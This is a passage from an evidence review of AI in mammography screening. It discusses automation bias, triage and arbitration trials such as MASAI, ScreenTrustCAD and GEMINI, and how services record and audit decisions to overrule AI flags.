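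Automation bias can make a radiologist less accurate than she would have been alone when the AI is wrong, even if AI support helps her find more cancers overall. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports on the AI-STREAM study in Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls.

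According to RSNA (the Radiological Society of North America), Dratsch suggested ways to reduce the bias, such as showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment did not test these. Warnings alone seem to have little effect. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even when told that the system was unreliable. Making the AI's output easier to check and paying more for accuracy helped in the maze experiments, but the participants were not clinicians.

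### Reading first and seeing the AI's result afterwards

The most popular countermeasure is to have the reader commit to her own opinion before she sees the AI's output. She can then compare the two, and if the system records her first opinion, the service can see every case in which she changed her mind. Reading first may also affect how jurors judge her if she turns out to be wrong. This approach requires a complete human reading of every case, plus time to reconsider, so it saves work only if the AI replaces another reader.

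Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output does not stop people from abandoning correct judgements. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. The important threshold was 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of this threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

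That is a harmful change in about 7% of assessments. The AI was right or agreed with the expert in many of the 560, so the rate of harmful changes when its suggestion was misleading must have been higher. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians using a language model who had first answered correctly gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system was wrong.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's heat map and verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a larger fall of 9.6 points among students. Counting both correct and incorrect AI feedback, students also became 3.4 points less accurate on X-rays that showed disease, so they missed more abnormalities after seeing the feedback.

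A second look can also make the reader more certain of a decision without changing it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating, they said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked about as often as they said that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Residents who gave that reason had gained confidence without finding anything new in the image. A service that asks for a reason with each change could distinguish changes based on new findings from those based on trust.

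The studies above can't show how much the order matters by itself, because they used different tasks and AI systems. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues varied the order for doctors using a language model. *AI Consilium* reports that these doctors diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. They didn't clearly do better than the AI alone in either order. If a person and an AI together do no better than the AI alone, the person is probably overruling it about as often when it is right as when it is wrong, or hardly overruling it at all.

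### Reviewing only the cases where the AI disagrees

A service can hide the AI's result until the human readers have finished, so that they cannot copy it, and then have someone review the mammograms that the readers judged normal but the AI flagged. This reviewer knows that the AI flagged the case, which may influence her decision. How arbitrators treat such flags is a separate problem.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a service that added this step after ordinary double reading. Over two pilots and a period of routine use, the AI flagged 2,606 of about 28,800 cases for review. The service recalled 70 more women and found 24 more cancers, or roughly one for every 110 flagged cases. The English second readers described earlier found one for about every 1,280 mammograms they read. Cancer was more common among the women at this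 service, which makes the AI look somewhat better in this comparison. Even so, the added review is a very good use of a radiologist's time, though it doesn't save any, because two people have already read every case.

The amount of extra work depends on the AI's threshold for flagging a case. In the pilots the AI flagged about 11% of cases, which was more than the site could handle, so the service raised the threshold before routine use and the share fell to 7.4%. A higher threshold also misses some cancers that the lower one would have sent for review. Nobody looks again at a mammogram that the two readers and the AI have all passed.

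The step saves work only if the AI replaces one of the two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and examinations above a set score went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

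Replacing a reader with AI can also produce many more false alarms. A meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that services and simulations using the AI as an independent reader detected about as many cancers as before, but the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The largest rises came from studies that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. The Dutch use this rule with two human readers, but it works much worse when one reader flags many healthy women.

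### Letting the AI decide how many people read

The strongest evidence for reducing human reading comes from MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial whose sensitivity figures appeared at the start of this reference. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

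1. The AI (Transpara 1.7.0) scored each mammogram in its group from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, which were about 92% of the total. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and the second could see the first one's decision.
3. The radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at the image without the marks before turning them on.
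4. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. They could take any difficult case to a consensus meeting.

So MASAI combined several of the arrangements above. Lång and colleagues also used automation bias deliberately. They expected readers who knew that a mammogram was low risk to recall fewer healthy women, and readers who knew that it was high risk to miss fewer cancers.

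Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report that human readings fell by 44.2%, from 109,692 to 61,248, or from about 2.1 per woman to about 1.2. They counted the readings but did not time them. In the interim analysis of 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues estimated that one radiologist would have saved 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 readings an hour with or without AI.

The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would let more cancers through. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The counts were 82 and 93, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the difference may well be due to chance, and the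 trial does not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so the trial does show that the procedure is unlikely to be much worse than double reading on this measure.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet 65 more were diagnosed in the AI group. Some of these would probably have come to light after the two years of follow-up, and finding them early may help the women. Others may never have caused illness. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, even if screening misses as many dangerous cancers as before.

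In MASAI's comparison group, second readers could see the first reader's decision, which was associated with lower sensitivity in the Dutch programme. A service that already blinds its second readers might therefore gain less from switching to MASAI's procedure. All the reading took place at one centre, where 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. The trial also used only one type of mammography machine.

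### What MASAI leaves unknown about each check

MASAI compared two complete procedures, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. The gain could have come from the marks, the visible scores, the instruction about the top 1%, or better use of the second reader. The trial also doesn't show how often radiologists caught an AI error, or how often a low score led them to miss a cancer they would otherwise have seen. Lång and colleagues argue that the unchanged rate of false alarms (1.5% in both groups) counts against a harmful automation bias. It is evidence against harm from false flags, but harm from false reassurance would show up in the interval cancers. The total number of those shows only that any such harm did not clearly outweigh the benefits.

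The interim results do show where the radiologists' work was productive. The last column gives the number of women per cancer found.

| AI score | Radiologists per mammogram | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, below the top 1% | 2 | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| Top 1% | 2 | 490 | 136 | 4 |

The radiologists did not always follow the scores. Their instructions favoured recalling women in the top group, but they recalled only 189 of the 490, and 72% of those 189 had cancer.

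Radiologists read about 5,000 low-scoring mammograms for each cancer they found, which takes 100 hours at 50 an hour. Second readers in England find many more cancers for the same amount of reading. This low yield makes it tempting to adopt the most radical arrangement, in which people read only the mammograms that the AI selects.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. The study estimated that sending only the high-scoring examinations to radiologists would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. MASAI's figures are similar. If nobody had read the mammograms that scored 1 to 7, the service would have skipped 76% of all mammograms and missed 6 of its 244 cancers, or 2.5%.

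Both percentages count only the cancers that human readers found. The MASAI radiologists knew the scores were low, so they may have missed some cancers that a reader who hadn't seen the scores would have caught. In the meta-analysis, triage left cancer detection almost unchanged (a ratio of 1.02) and reduced recalls by 11%, but each study had set its threshold to preserve the programme's usual sensitivity, which partly explains why the ratio is near 1.

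Under this arrangement, no clinician checks the mammograms of women whom the AI does not select. Their only protection is the system's track record, which the service would have to monitor closely. Images from the wrong patient or too blurred to read could also go unnoticed unless someone else had the job of checking for them. MASAI provides no direct evidence for this arrangement, because a person read every mammogram in the trial. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

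### The British trial that compares two arrangements with double reading

Edith, the British trial, will compare two of these arrangements with double reading. It is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its trial registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025). Each centre is randomly assigned one AI product and uses both arrangements as well as double reading, with one of the three chosen at random for each clinic day.

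In the first AI procedure, one person reads the mammogram, and the AI then replaces the second reader by checking for cancers the first may have missed. In the second procedure, the AI scores the mammogram first and the readers know its result. One person reads the low-scoring mammograms and two read the high-scoring ones, while those with very high scores always go to arbitration. In both procedures, human arbitrators settle every disagreement.

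The researchers will count detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain and accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They plan to compare the two AI procedures with double reading rather than with each other, so the main analysis will not directly test whether reading before or after the AI is better. They will also record how readers behave, including how performance varies with experience and time on task, which may help to explain any difference.

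The registry gave May 2026 as the planned start. NHS England announced in November 2026 that recruitment had begun at Cambridge, the first site. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, and counting the interval cancers will take at least three more years, so the final results are unlikely before the end of 2031. Services may not wait for them. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists told LBC that over 20% of breast radiologists are likely to have retired by 2030.

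### Whether regular AI use erodes the skill of checking

Every arrangement that includes a clinician relies on her ability to read without the AI. Experiments on automation bias suggest that experience is her best protection against the AI's errors, and she gains that experience by reading. If she sees the AI's answer every time, she may get less practice at finding things herself.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, which *Augmentation or erosion* lists with breast screening as a field with strong trial evidence that AI helps. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had started using it. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced,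 and in 22.4% of patients examined without AI afterwards.

A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients if the AI caused it. But the study was observational and covered 1,443 examinations over a few months, and the workload or the patients may have changed at the same time. It also does not show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just paying less attention when the AI was off, and inattention would be easier to correct. Colonoscopy involves steering a camera as well as recognising what it shows, so the effect may be a different size for mammograms.

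MASAI is less reassuring here than its size suggests. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group, so about half of their sessions were without AI. If a service adopted the procedure for everyone, its radiologists would no longer get that practice in reading without AI. The service would also need far fewer readings. If it kept all its staff, someone who now reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 2,800, well below the minimum for English readers.

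Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow over time if readers see the AI as safe. A service that adopts the software could also keep some sessions, chosen at random, free of AI. This would reduce the saving, but readers would stay in practice and the service could measure how well they still read alone. New readers probably need these sessions most. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could learn from seeing an experienced colleague's decisions, though their own readings would be less independent. An AI that shows only a box and a score would reduce their independence just as much and teach them less, because they could not ask it to explain its output.

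## Settling a disagreement with an AI reader

When two human readers disagree about a mammogram in England, the arbitrators can look up why one of them wanted a recall. That reader has entered a reason in the records system and may have drawn the suspicious area on a diagram. When one of the readers is an AI, the arbitrators usually get its recommendation and some outlined areas on the image, and some products also show a score. Without a stated reason, the arbitrators have to find their own grounds for a recall or dismiss the AI's recommendation to recall.

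Clinicians who disagree with an AI reader can look at the marked area again, compare it with earlier mammograms, ask another reader, or recall the woman for more tests. The first three usually take minutes at most, but only a recall brings new evidence.

### How often an AI and human readers disagree

At the operating points that British services have tried, an AI disagrees with human readers much more often than they disagree with each other. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied a London centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Its two human readers disagreed on 3.9% of women, compared with 9.4% with Google's AI as the second reader.

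Most of the extra disagreements are cases that only the AI flags. At the Derby and Burton screening service, an AI ran in the background on 9,547 cases. It flagged for recall 11.9% of women whom the human readers had cleared, while the readers recalled 1.5% whom the AI had cleared, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*.

At a stricter threshold, an AI can flag fewer women than radiologists do. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram, the AI flagged 5.5% of the 54,991 women and at least one radiologist flagged 6.6%. The AI flagged 1,886 women whom neither radiologist flagged, and the radiologists flagged 2,487 whom the AI did not flag. These figures come from the counts in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025).

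### Which flags the Swedish radiologists acted on

The table shows which flags led to a recall after the consensus discussions in ScreenTrustCAD. The last column is the number of cancers found divided by the number of women flagged, including those who were not recalled after discussion.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women discussed | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalls with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
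|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 283 |

The radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by a colleague as one flagged only by the AI, yet the women recalled after a lone AI flag were over six times as likely to have cancer. Cancer was also more common among women recalled when the AI and one radiologist agreed (61 of 244) than among those recalled when two radiologists agreed with each other but not with the AI (nine of 360).

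One of the 19 cancers that only the AI flagged was in a 55-year-old woman whose mammogram both radiologists had passed. It was 9 mm across and had already reached a lymph node, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. But the AI's higher yield partly reflects cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of AI-only recalls found invasive cancer, compared with about 3% of recalls that one radiologist prompted. A little over half of the 19 cancers were therefore invasive.

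The radiologists chose which of the women flagged only by the AI to recall, so the 22% cancer rate among those recalled doesn't show that the radiologists should have recalled many more. For example, an AI might flag 1,000 women, of whom 40 have a visible lump and a 22% chance of cancer, and 960 have a faint pattern and a 0.5% chance. A radiologist might flag another 1,000 women, of whom 140 have a 3.4% chance and 860 have a 0.5% chance. A panel that recalls every woman with at least a 2% chance, whoever flagged her, will recall 4% of the AI's cases and 14% of the radiologist's. It will find cancer in about 22% of the women recalled from the AI's group and 3.4% of those recalled from the radiologist's. These figures are close to the Swedish results, even though the panel applied the same threshold to both groups.

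The women the Swedish panels dismissed were almost certainly at much lower risk than those they recalled. If 22% of the 1,800 dismissed AI-only cases had been cancers, that would have been about 400 cancers, while all the recalls in the table found 235. Dembrower and colleagues accept that the panels may have recalled fewer of the women flagged only by the AI because the signs were less obvious to a radiologist, rather than because the panels mistrusted the software. They plan to count the interval cancers among the dismissed women, which would help show how many flags the panels were wrong to dismiss.

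Even so, the panels probably dismissed too many of the AI's flags or too few of their colleagues'. Among women whom two radiologists had flagged, the panels recalled 40 for every cancer found. Some of the 1,800 women they dismissed very likely had at least that chance of cancer. If the panels had recalled AI-only cases as often as cases that one radiologist had flagged, they would have recalled about 180 more women and, at one cancer in 40, found four or five more cancers. They might have gained more by dismissing some of their colleagues' flags, which would have spared healthy women a recall.

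### Why some panels recall almost nobody

Three other services have reviewed cases that an AI flagged after human readers had cleared them. The largest British evaluation of this kind is GEMINI, which ran in Aberdeen in 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The table compares GEMINI with the Swedish trial, the Derby and Burton service, and the Hungarian service in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*.

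| Service | AI-only cases reviewed | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| GEMINI, Scotland | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 |
| Hungary | 2,606 | 70 (2.7%) | 24 |
| Derby and Burton, England | 1,135 | 1 (0.1%) | 0 |

Derby and Burton recalled one woman, who turned out to be healthy, and the radiologists there concluded that the AI was not fit for routine use. They may be right about the product they used, which also missed eight of the 91 cancers they found. But a panel that dismisses nearly every flag will find almost no cancers however good the software is, so they would need to follow up the dismissed women to know whether the AI was right about them.

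In the study by Warren and colleagues, about 3 in 1,000 women had an interval cancer, and the AI had flagged the mammograms of 27% of those with one. If Derby's software and patients were similar, roughly eight women there had a flagged mammogram and would develop an interval cancer within about three years.

The instructions to the panel may explain part of the difference. In GEMINI, two or three senior readers reviewed each case. They were told to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer as well as those with clearly suspicious findings. In effect, they had to ask whether auditors would criticise them if the woman later developed an interval cancer. For four of the 11 cancers they found, a reader had already decided against recall at ordinary arbitration.

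The GEMINI panels settled 63% of the cases within 30 seconds and over 90% within two minutes. Even if every review involved three people and took as long as its time band allowed, the panels used about five hours of readers' time for each cancer they found, compared with 20 hours or more for an ordinary second reader. Panels recalled a higher proportion of the women whose cases took longer, presumably because doubtful cases take more time to discuss. But they found three of the 11 cancers in reviews that lasted under 30 seconds, so a quick decision was not necessarily careless.

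Readers act on AI flags much more often when the software reserves them for very suspicious cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" used in the German study PRAIM, which selected the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of those women would have been recalled anyway because the other radiologist had flagged them, so the alerts do not account for all 204 diagnoses. Still, radiologists took the alerts seriously, spending a median of 99 seconds on these examinations, compared with 16 seconds on those the AI had tagged as normal.

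### What arbitration did to the AI's early warnings

Follow-up in a live trial takes years, so Warren and colleagues used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Most of the women were screened in 2016, and their records showed who had developed cancer within 39 months. One arm of the study kept the first and second readers' original decisions, and the other replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Working in pairs, 22 accredited readers then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration under each centre's rules.

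The arbitrators first looked at the current and earlier mammograms. They then saw the first reader's opinion and, where the AI had replaced the second reader, the AI's boxes but not its scores. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI for reading before, so they all watched a ten-minute video and went through 100 training cases that showed the AI's decision and the correct answer.

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of initial readings for the women whose mammograms the AI could process, but it raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other, which already arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that if an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, readers would still save 36% of their time at the first centre and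 44% at the second, but applying that assumption to their counts gives a saving of about a third at each. Whichever estimate is right, a service that planned its staffing from the number of initial readings would be short of arbitrators.

The final decisions were about equally accurate in both arms, but before arbitration the AI had flagged many cancers that the original readers had missed. The table shows the share of each group that at least one reader had flagged before arbitration and the share that the arbitrators then recalled.

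| Group | Two people, before | Two people, after | One person and AI, before | One person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

When the AI was one of the two readers, at least one reader flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, and the arbitrators kept 12. When both readers were people, at least one flagged 21, and the arbitrators kept 8. Most of the AI's apparent ability to find cancers three years early was therefore lost at arbitration. Similarly, in a simulation by Sharma and colleagues (2023), *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, only 27 of the 111 interval cancers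 that the AI flagged were still flagged in the final decision, because most of the original readers had not recalled those women.

The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 women who did have cancer or later developed it. Thirteen of these cancers came to light at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next screen. Experts had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of the women:

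- In 36, the AI had not marked the cancer at all.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but had also put boxes elsewhere.
- In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one cancer and missed another.
- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.

In the first group, the AI was right to recommend a recall, but the box it drew didn't help the arbitrators. Those who saw healthy tissue in the box read it correctly. The problem also occurs outside arbitrated cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested the AI alone. When it flagged a future interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88.0% of the time and the exact spot 58.1%.

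Arbitrators may not have been able to see a cancer even where the AI marked the right place. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists looked back at correctly placed AI marks on mammograms from before a diagnosis. They classed 83% to 89% of the mammograms taken two years before the diagnosis, depending on the AI model, as normal or as showing only a faint, non-specific sign. Some of the 24 clean marks in London were probably of this kind.

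The dismissals also have to be weighed against the false alarms that arbitration removed. The AI recommended recall for 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them. Recalling everyone whose AI flag they dismissed would have meant recalling 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer, or 48 if we count only the women whose cancer the AI had marked. A second reader in the Dutch programme added between six and seven recalls of healthy women for each extra cancer found. The assessment clinic might not have found the London cancers either, since many were not yet apparent to experienced readers.

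Some of these women should have been recalled, and the study points to possible reasons they were not. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all the women with cancer. Extra boxes may have distracted the arbitrators or made the software look unreliable. Earlier mammograms were available for 75.3% of the 93, compared with 50.5% of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI. Arbitrators may have dismissed a marked spot because it had not changed since an earlier mammogram, which the AI does not use.

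In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the research, Xi and Golden (2026) treat the 93 cases as a reason to build trust among readers and make the AI's results easier to explain. More trust would not have helped with the 36 misplaced recommendations, and many healthy women would have been called back. A label such as "calcium specks" next to each box seems more promising, because an arbitrator can check it against the image. Warren and colleagues suggest such labels, along with a confidence value for each box and software that considers earlier mammograms.

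### Whether readers are harder on an AI than on a colleague

The Swedish and London results cannot show whether arbitrators would have treated the same mark differently if a person had made it. A French experiment comes closer. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI acted as first readers. Four other radiologists then read every woman's mammogram with a first reader's marks in view, and could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own. The marks all looked the same, and the researchers randomised whether they came from the AI or a person and whether the second reader knew which.

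The AI had about the same sensitivity as the human first readers (83.6% compared with 84.3%), because the researchers had set its threshold to match theirs. Its specificity was much lower, at 71.5% compared with 84.5%. Its overall accuracy was 74.0%, and theirs was 84.5%. (The paper's abstract gives the AI an accuracy of 80.8%, but the results section shows that this was the accuracy of the final decisions after a radiologist had reviewed the AI's marks.)

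Second readers therefore improved on the AI by almost seven percentage points. When the first reader was a person, they improved accuracy by half a point, to 85.0%. The AI had made more mistakes for them to correct, but that does not fully explain the larger improvement. When Sossavi and colleagues compared cases in which the first reader was equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Most of this advantage came from second readers correcting the AI's false alarms.

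Knowing whether the first reader was a person or the AI also helped second readers correct mistakes. They corrected a mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew and in 13.6% when they did not. These are shares of all readings, including those with no mistake to correct, and they combine human and AI first readers.

The same scepticism led second readers to dismiss 13 correct AI marks, but no correct marks from a colleague. The AI would have marked about 160 cancers across these readings, so they rejected roughly one in 12. The rejected cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Readers knew the mark came from the AI in seven of the 13 dismissals and did not know in the other six, so telling them the source did not obviously lead to more dismissals.

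These radiologists behaved very differently from those who followed wrong suggestions in the experiments on automation bias. They had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, and saw false marks often enough to learn to doubt the AI's marks. They were more sceptical of some marks than others, clearing 63% of the false marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. A reader can usually recognise a large, coarse calcification as harmless, but a mass is harder to rule out from one set of images. The radiologists also had no earlier mammograms, which might have helped them clear more of the masses.

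The experiment supports telling arbitrators which marks came from the AI. It is weaker evidence about how often they would dismiss a correct mark in practice. Over a third of the women had cancer, and even after adjusting for the usual rate of cancer, the readers would have recalled about 200 women in every 1,000, which is too high for routine screening.

### When a reader suspects cancer and the AI does not

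Arbitrators also see cases that a person has flagged and the AI has marked as normal. In the PRAIM group where radiologists could use the AI, it marked 154,891 mammograms as normal, and 8,032 of these still went to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. When an AI with this record marks a mammogram as normal, arbitrators have a good reason to look harder at a vague finding before recalling the woman.

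Arbitrators should not let the AI cancel a recall by itself. At Derby and Burton, both human readers had flagged seven of the eight cancers that the AI missed. In ScreenTrustCAD, 18 of the 235 cancers were in women whom only radiologists had flagged. The reader can also explain her suspicion, while the AI provides no reasoning for the arbitrators to examine.

### What to record when overruling the AI

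An arbitrator who dismisses an AI flag may have to defend that decision years later, and the service needs to be able to learn from it. The difficulties in these studies suggest that the record should include:

1. The software version, its operating point, and the position of each mark, with its score if there is one. The Hungarian service changed its threshold between its pilots and routine use, so a later reviewer could not assume which cases the software would have flagged.
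2. What the arbitrators saw at each mark, and why they did not recall the woman.
3. The date of any earlier mammogram they compared.
4. Who took part, and whether anyone wanted a recall.

Recording the reason for a dismissal has to be quick, because a service that dismissed 3,000 AI flags a year would spend 25 hours on these records at 30 seconds each. The reasons recorded in GEMINI would make a usable short list. Its panels dismissed 53.6% of the flags they reviewed and overruled because earlier images showed no notable change, 30.2% because the marked area looked benign and 7.0% because it showed calcium in a blood vessel. Less common reasons included a surgical scar and an earlier assessment that had found no cancer.

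"No change" is a stronger reason when the earlier mammogram is older. In the English study of interval cancers described earlier, the visible cancers that had looked suspicious at screening took a median of 448 days to double in volume. At that rate, a cancer grows about 75% wider in three years and about 20% wider in one. An arbitrator could reasonably expect to notice three years of growth but might miss one year of it. Some cancers grow more slowly, which is another reason to record the date and look for growth over more than one screening round.

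"Nothing visible" needs its own category because an arbitrator who sees nothing at the mark has no other explanation for why the software flagged it. One who writes "benign calcification" has made a claim that a colleague can check. "Nothing visible" applied to 2.4% of GEMINI's dismissals, or about 31 women.

### When a dismissed flag might justify earlier follow-up

If the panel dismisses the AI's flag, the woman would normally wait two or three years for her next mammogram, but the London figures suggest that she is at higher risk than most. Arbitrators overruled about 2,400 AI recalls, and 80 of those women (3.3%) had an interval cancer or a cancer at the next screen, compared with 0.8% of all the women in the study. An AI mark on healthy tissue is no reason to biopsy that spot, but the woman may still benefit from an earlier screen.

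A Korean study of 82,899 women similarly found that those whom the AI had flagged but radiologists had cleared were 2.3 times as likely to develop cancer within five years as those whom both had cleared (Hall, 2025, *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk with Initial Concordance*). The participants' average age was 43 and most had dense breasts, so the ratio may differ in European programmes.

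Bringing back every dismissed woman after a year would still require many extra mammograms. In London, it would have meant about 2,400, or one for every 19 women screened. Only 28 of the dismissed women had an interval cancer. They stood to gain most, but an extra mammogram would have found only some of their cancers. In GEMINI, where the AI flagged more cases, about one woman in eight would have needed an extra mammogram. None of these studies tested whether earlier follow-up helps.

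A trial could start with women whom both the AI and at least one radiologist have flagged. In the Korean study, women flagged by both but not diagnosed with cancer at the time had a five-year cancer risk of 3.74%, above the 3% that American guidelines treat as high. In ScreenTrustCAD, the panels dismissed 472 women whom the AI and one or both radiologists had flagged, fewer than 1% of all those screened. A service could manage to see that many women again after a year. It might also include women on whom the panel was split, women with no earlier mammogram to compare, and women whom the AI has marked in the same place at two consecutive screenings.

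Other researchers would use the AI's score to choose whom to follow up, whether or not a reader has dismissed a flag. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes a proposal to give supplemental screening to women who score above a threshold, even if their mammograms show no visible sign of cancer. RSNA's *AI identifies interval breast cancer* reports that the top 20% of scores from Mirai, a model that predicts future risk, contained 42.4% of interval cancers. That is about twice the share expected by chance, but following up this group would mean extra imaging for one woman in five.

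### How to audit the flags that people overrule

A service can find out which dismissals were mistakes by linking its records of overruled flags to later cancer diagnoses. It should include cancers found at the next screen as well as interval cancers, and check whether each one appeared where the AI had marked. Without the location check, all 93 London cases would look like correct warnings that people had ignored.

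Radiologists then need to judge whether each woman should have been recalled. To limit hindsight bias, the service should mix these mammograms with others whose flags were dismissed but where the woman stayed healthy, and ask reviewers to decide on each before telling them the outcome. Reviewers can sort the cancers by whether they were plainly visible, showed a faint sign or showed nothing, as Moshina and colleagues did. Only the plainly visible cancers are clear evidence that the panel was careless. If most of the missed cancers showed nothing, more careful arbitration will not help much, and the service should consider new imaging or earlier follow-up.

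This audit takes about three years, but the service can get an earlier warning by tracking what share of AI-only flags each panel recalls. A rate near Derby's one in 1,000 could mean that the software is poor or that the panel has stopped taking it seriously. A second panel could help show which by reviewing a random sample of the dismissed cases without knowing the first panel's decision.

Arbitrators should see the results, including the false alarms they were right to dismiss. An arbitrator who hears only about the missed cancers is likely to start recalling more women, although London's arbitrators correctly dismissed about 25 flags for every one that turned out to matter. The service should audit dismissed human flags in the same way. It could then compare how often cancer followed dismissed AI flags and dismissed human flags, and learn whether its panels give a colleague's suspicion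 more weight than it deserves.

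## Where the comparison with a human second reader fails

Services that put an AI in a reader's place and send its disagreements to arbitration are treating it much like a colleague. The argument for doing so goes roughly like this:

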